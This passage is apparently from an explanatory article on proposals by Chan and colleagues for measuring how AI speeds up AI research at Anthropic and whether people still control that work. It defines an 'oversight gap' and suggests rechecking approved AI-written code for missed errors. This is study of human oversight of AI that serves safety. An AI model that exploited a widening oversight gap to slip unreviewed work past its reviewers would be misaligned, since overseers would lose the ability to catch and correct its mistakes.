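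| Is safety research keeping up? | The division of computing power, and surveys that separate safety staff from others | The company, while outsiders estimate the use of computing power |
| Do people still control the work? | Decisions that rely on AI, the permissions that AI systems have, and errors that reviewers missed | The company |

Randomised trials would be the most informative way to measure how much AI helps, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that trials take much more effort than surveys. Anthropic would also face the problem METR had, that some people refuse to work without AI. It could instead give some researchers a new internal model a few weeks before others. This would measure the benefit of the newer model rather than of AI as a whole, but nobody would have to give up a tool they already had.

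Several of the measures could get around Anthropic's objection to publishing commercially useful information. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. This could suit figures on how companies divide computing power between safety and other work, which was the subject of the check that Anthropic dropped. Totals protect secrets only if enough companies contribute, because if only two did, each could subtract its own figure to learn the other's. With too few companies, a government might have to publish a range or report only whether safety's share was rising or falling.

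Chan and colleagues are as concerned with human control as with speed. They define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. AI can narrow the gap by freeing researchers to check its work or by producing detailed logs for them to inspect. It can also widen the gap by producing more work than they can read or by leaving them too little practical experience to recognise a mistake.

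To measure the gap, a company could recheck AI-written work its staff had approved and count the errors they missed. Suppose experienced engineers re-examined 200 randomly chosen changes from six months earlier and found serious mistakes in 12. If a similar check a year before had found four, human review would have become less effective, or the AI's work harder to review. Chan and colleagues consider this the most demanding of their proposed measures of oversight, and suggest that companies start with simpler ones, such as recording how researchers divide their time. They would be especially worried if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in the AI's work.

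The increase in code at Anthropic makes this a practical concern. Contributors would each have to read about eight times as much code as before if they still reviewed one another's work line by line. If they stopped reading it, they would probably merge more code.
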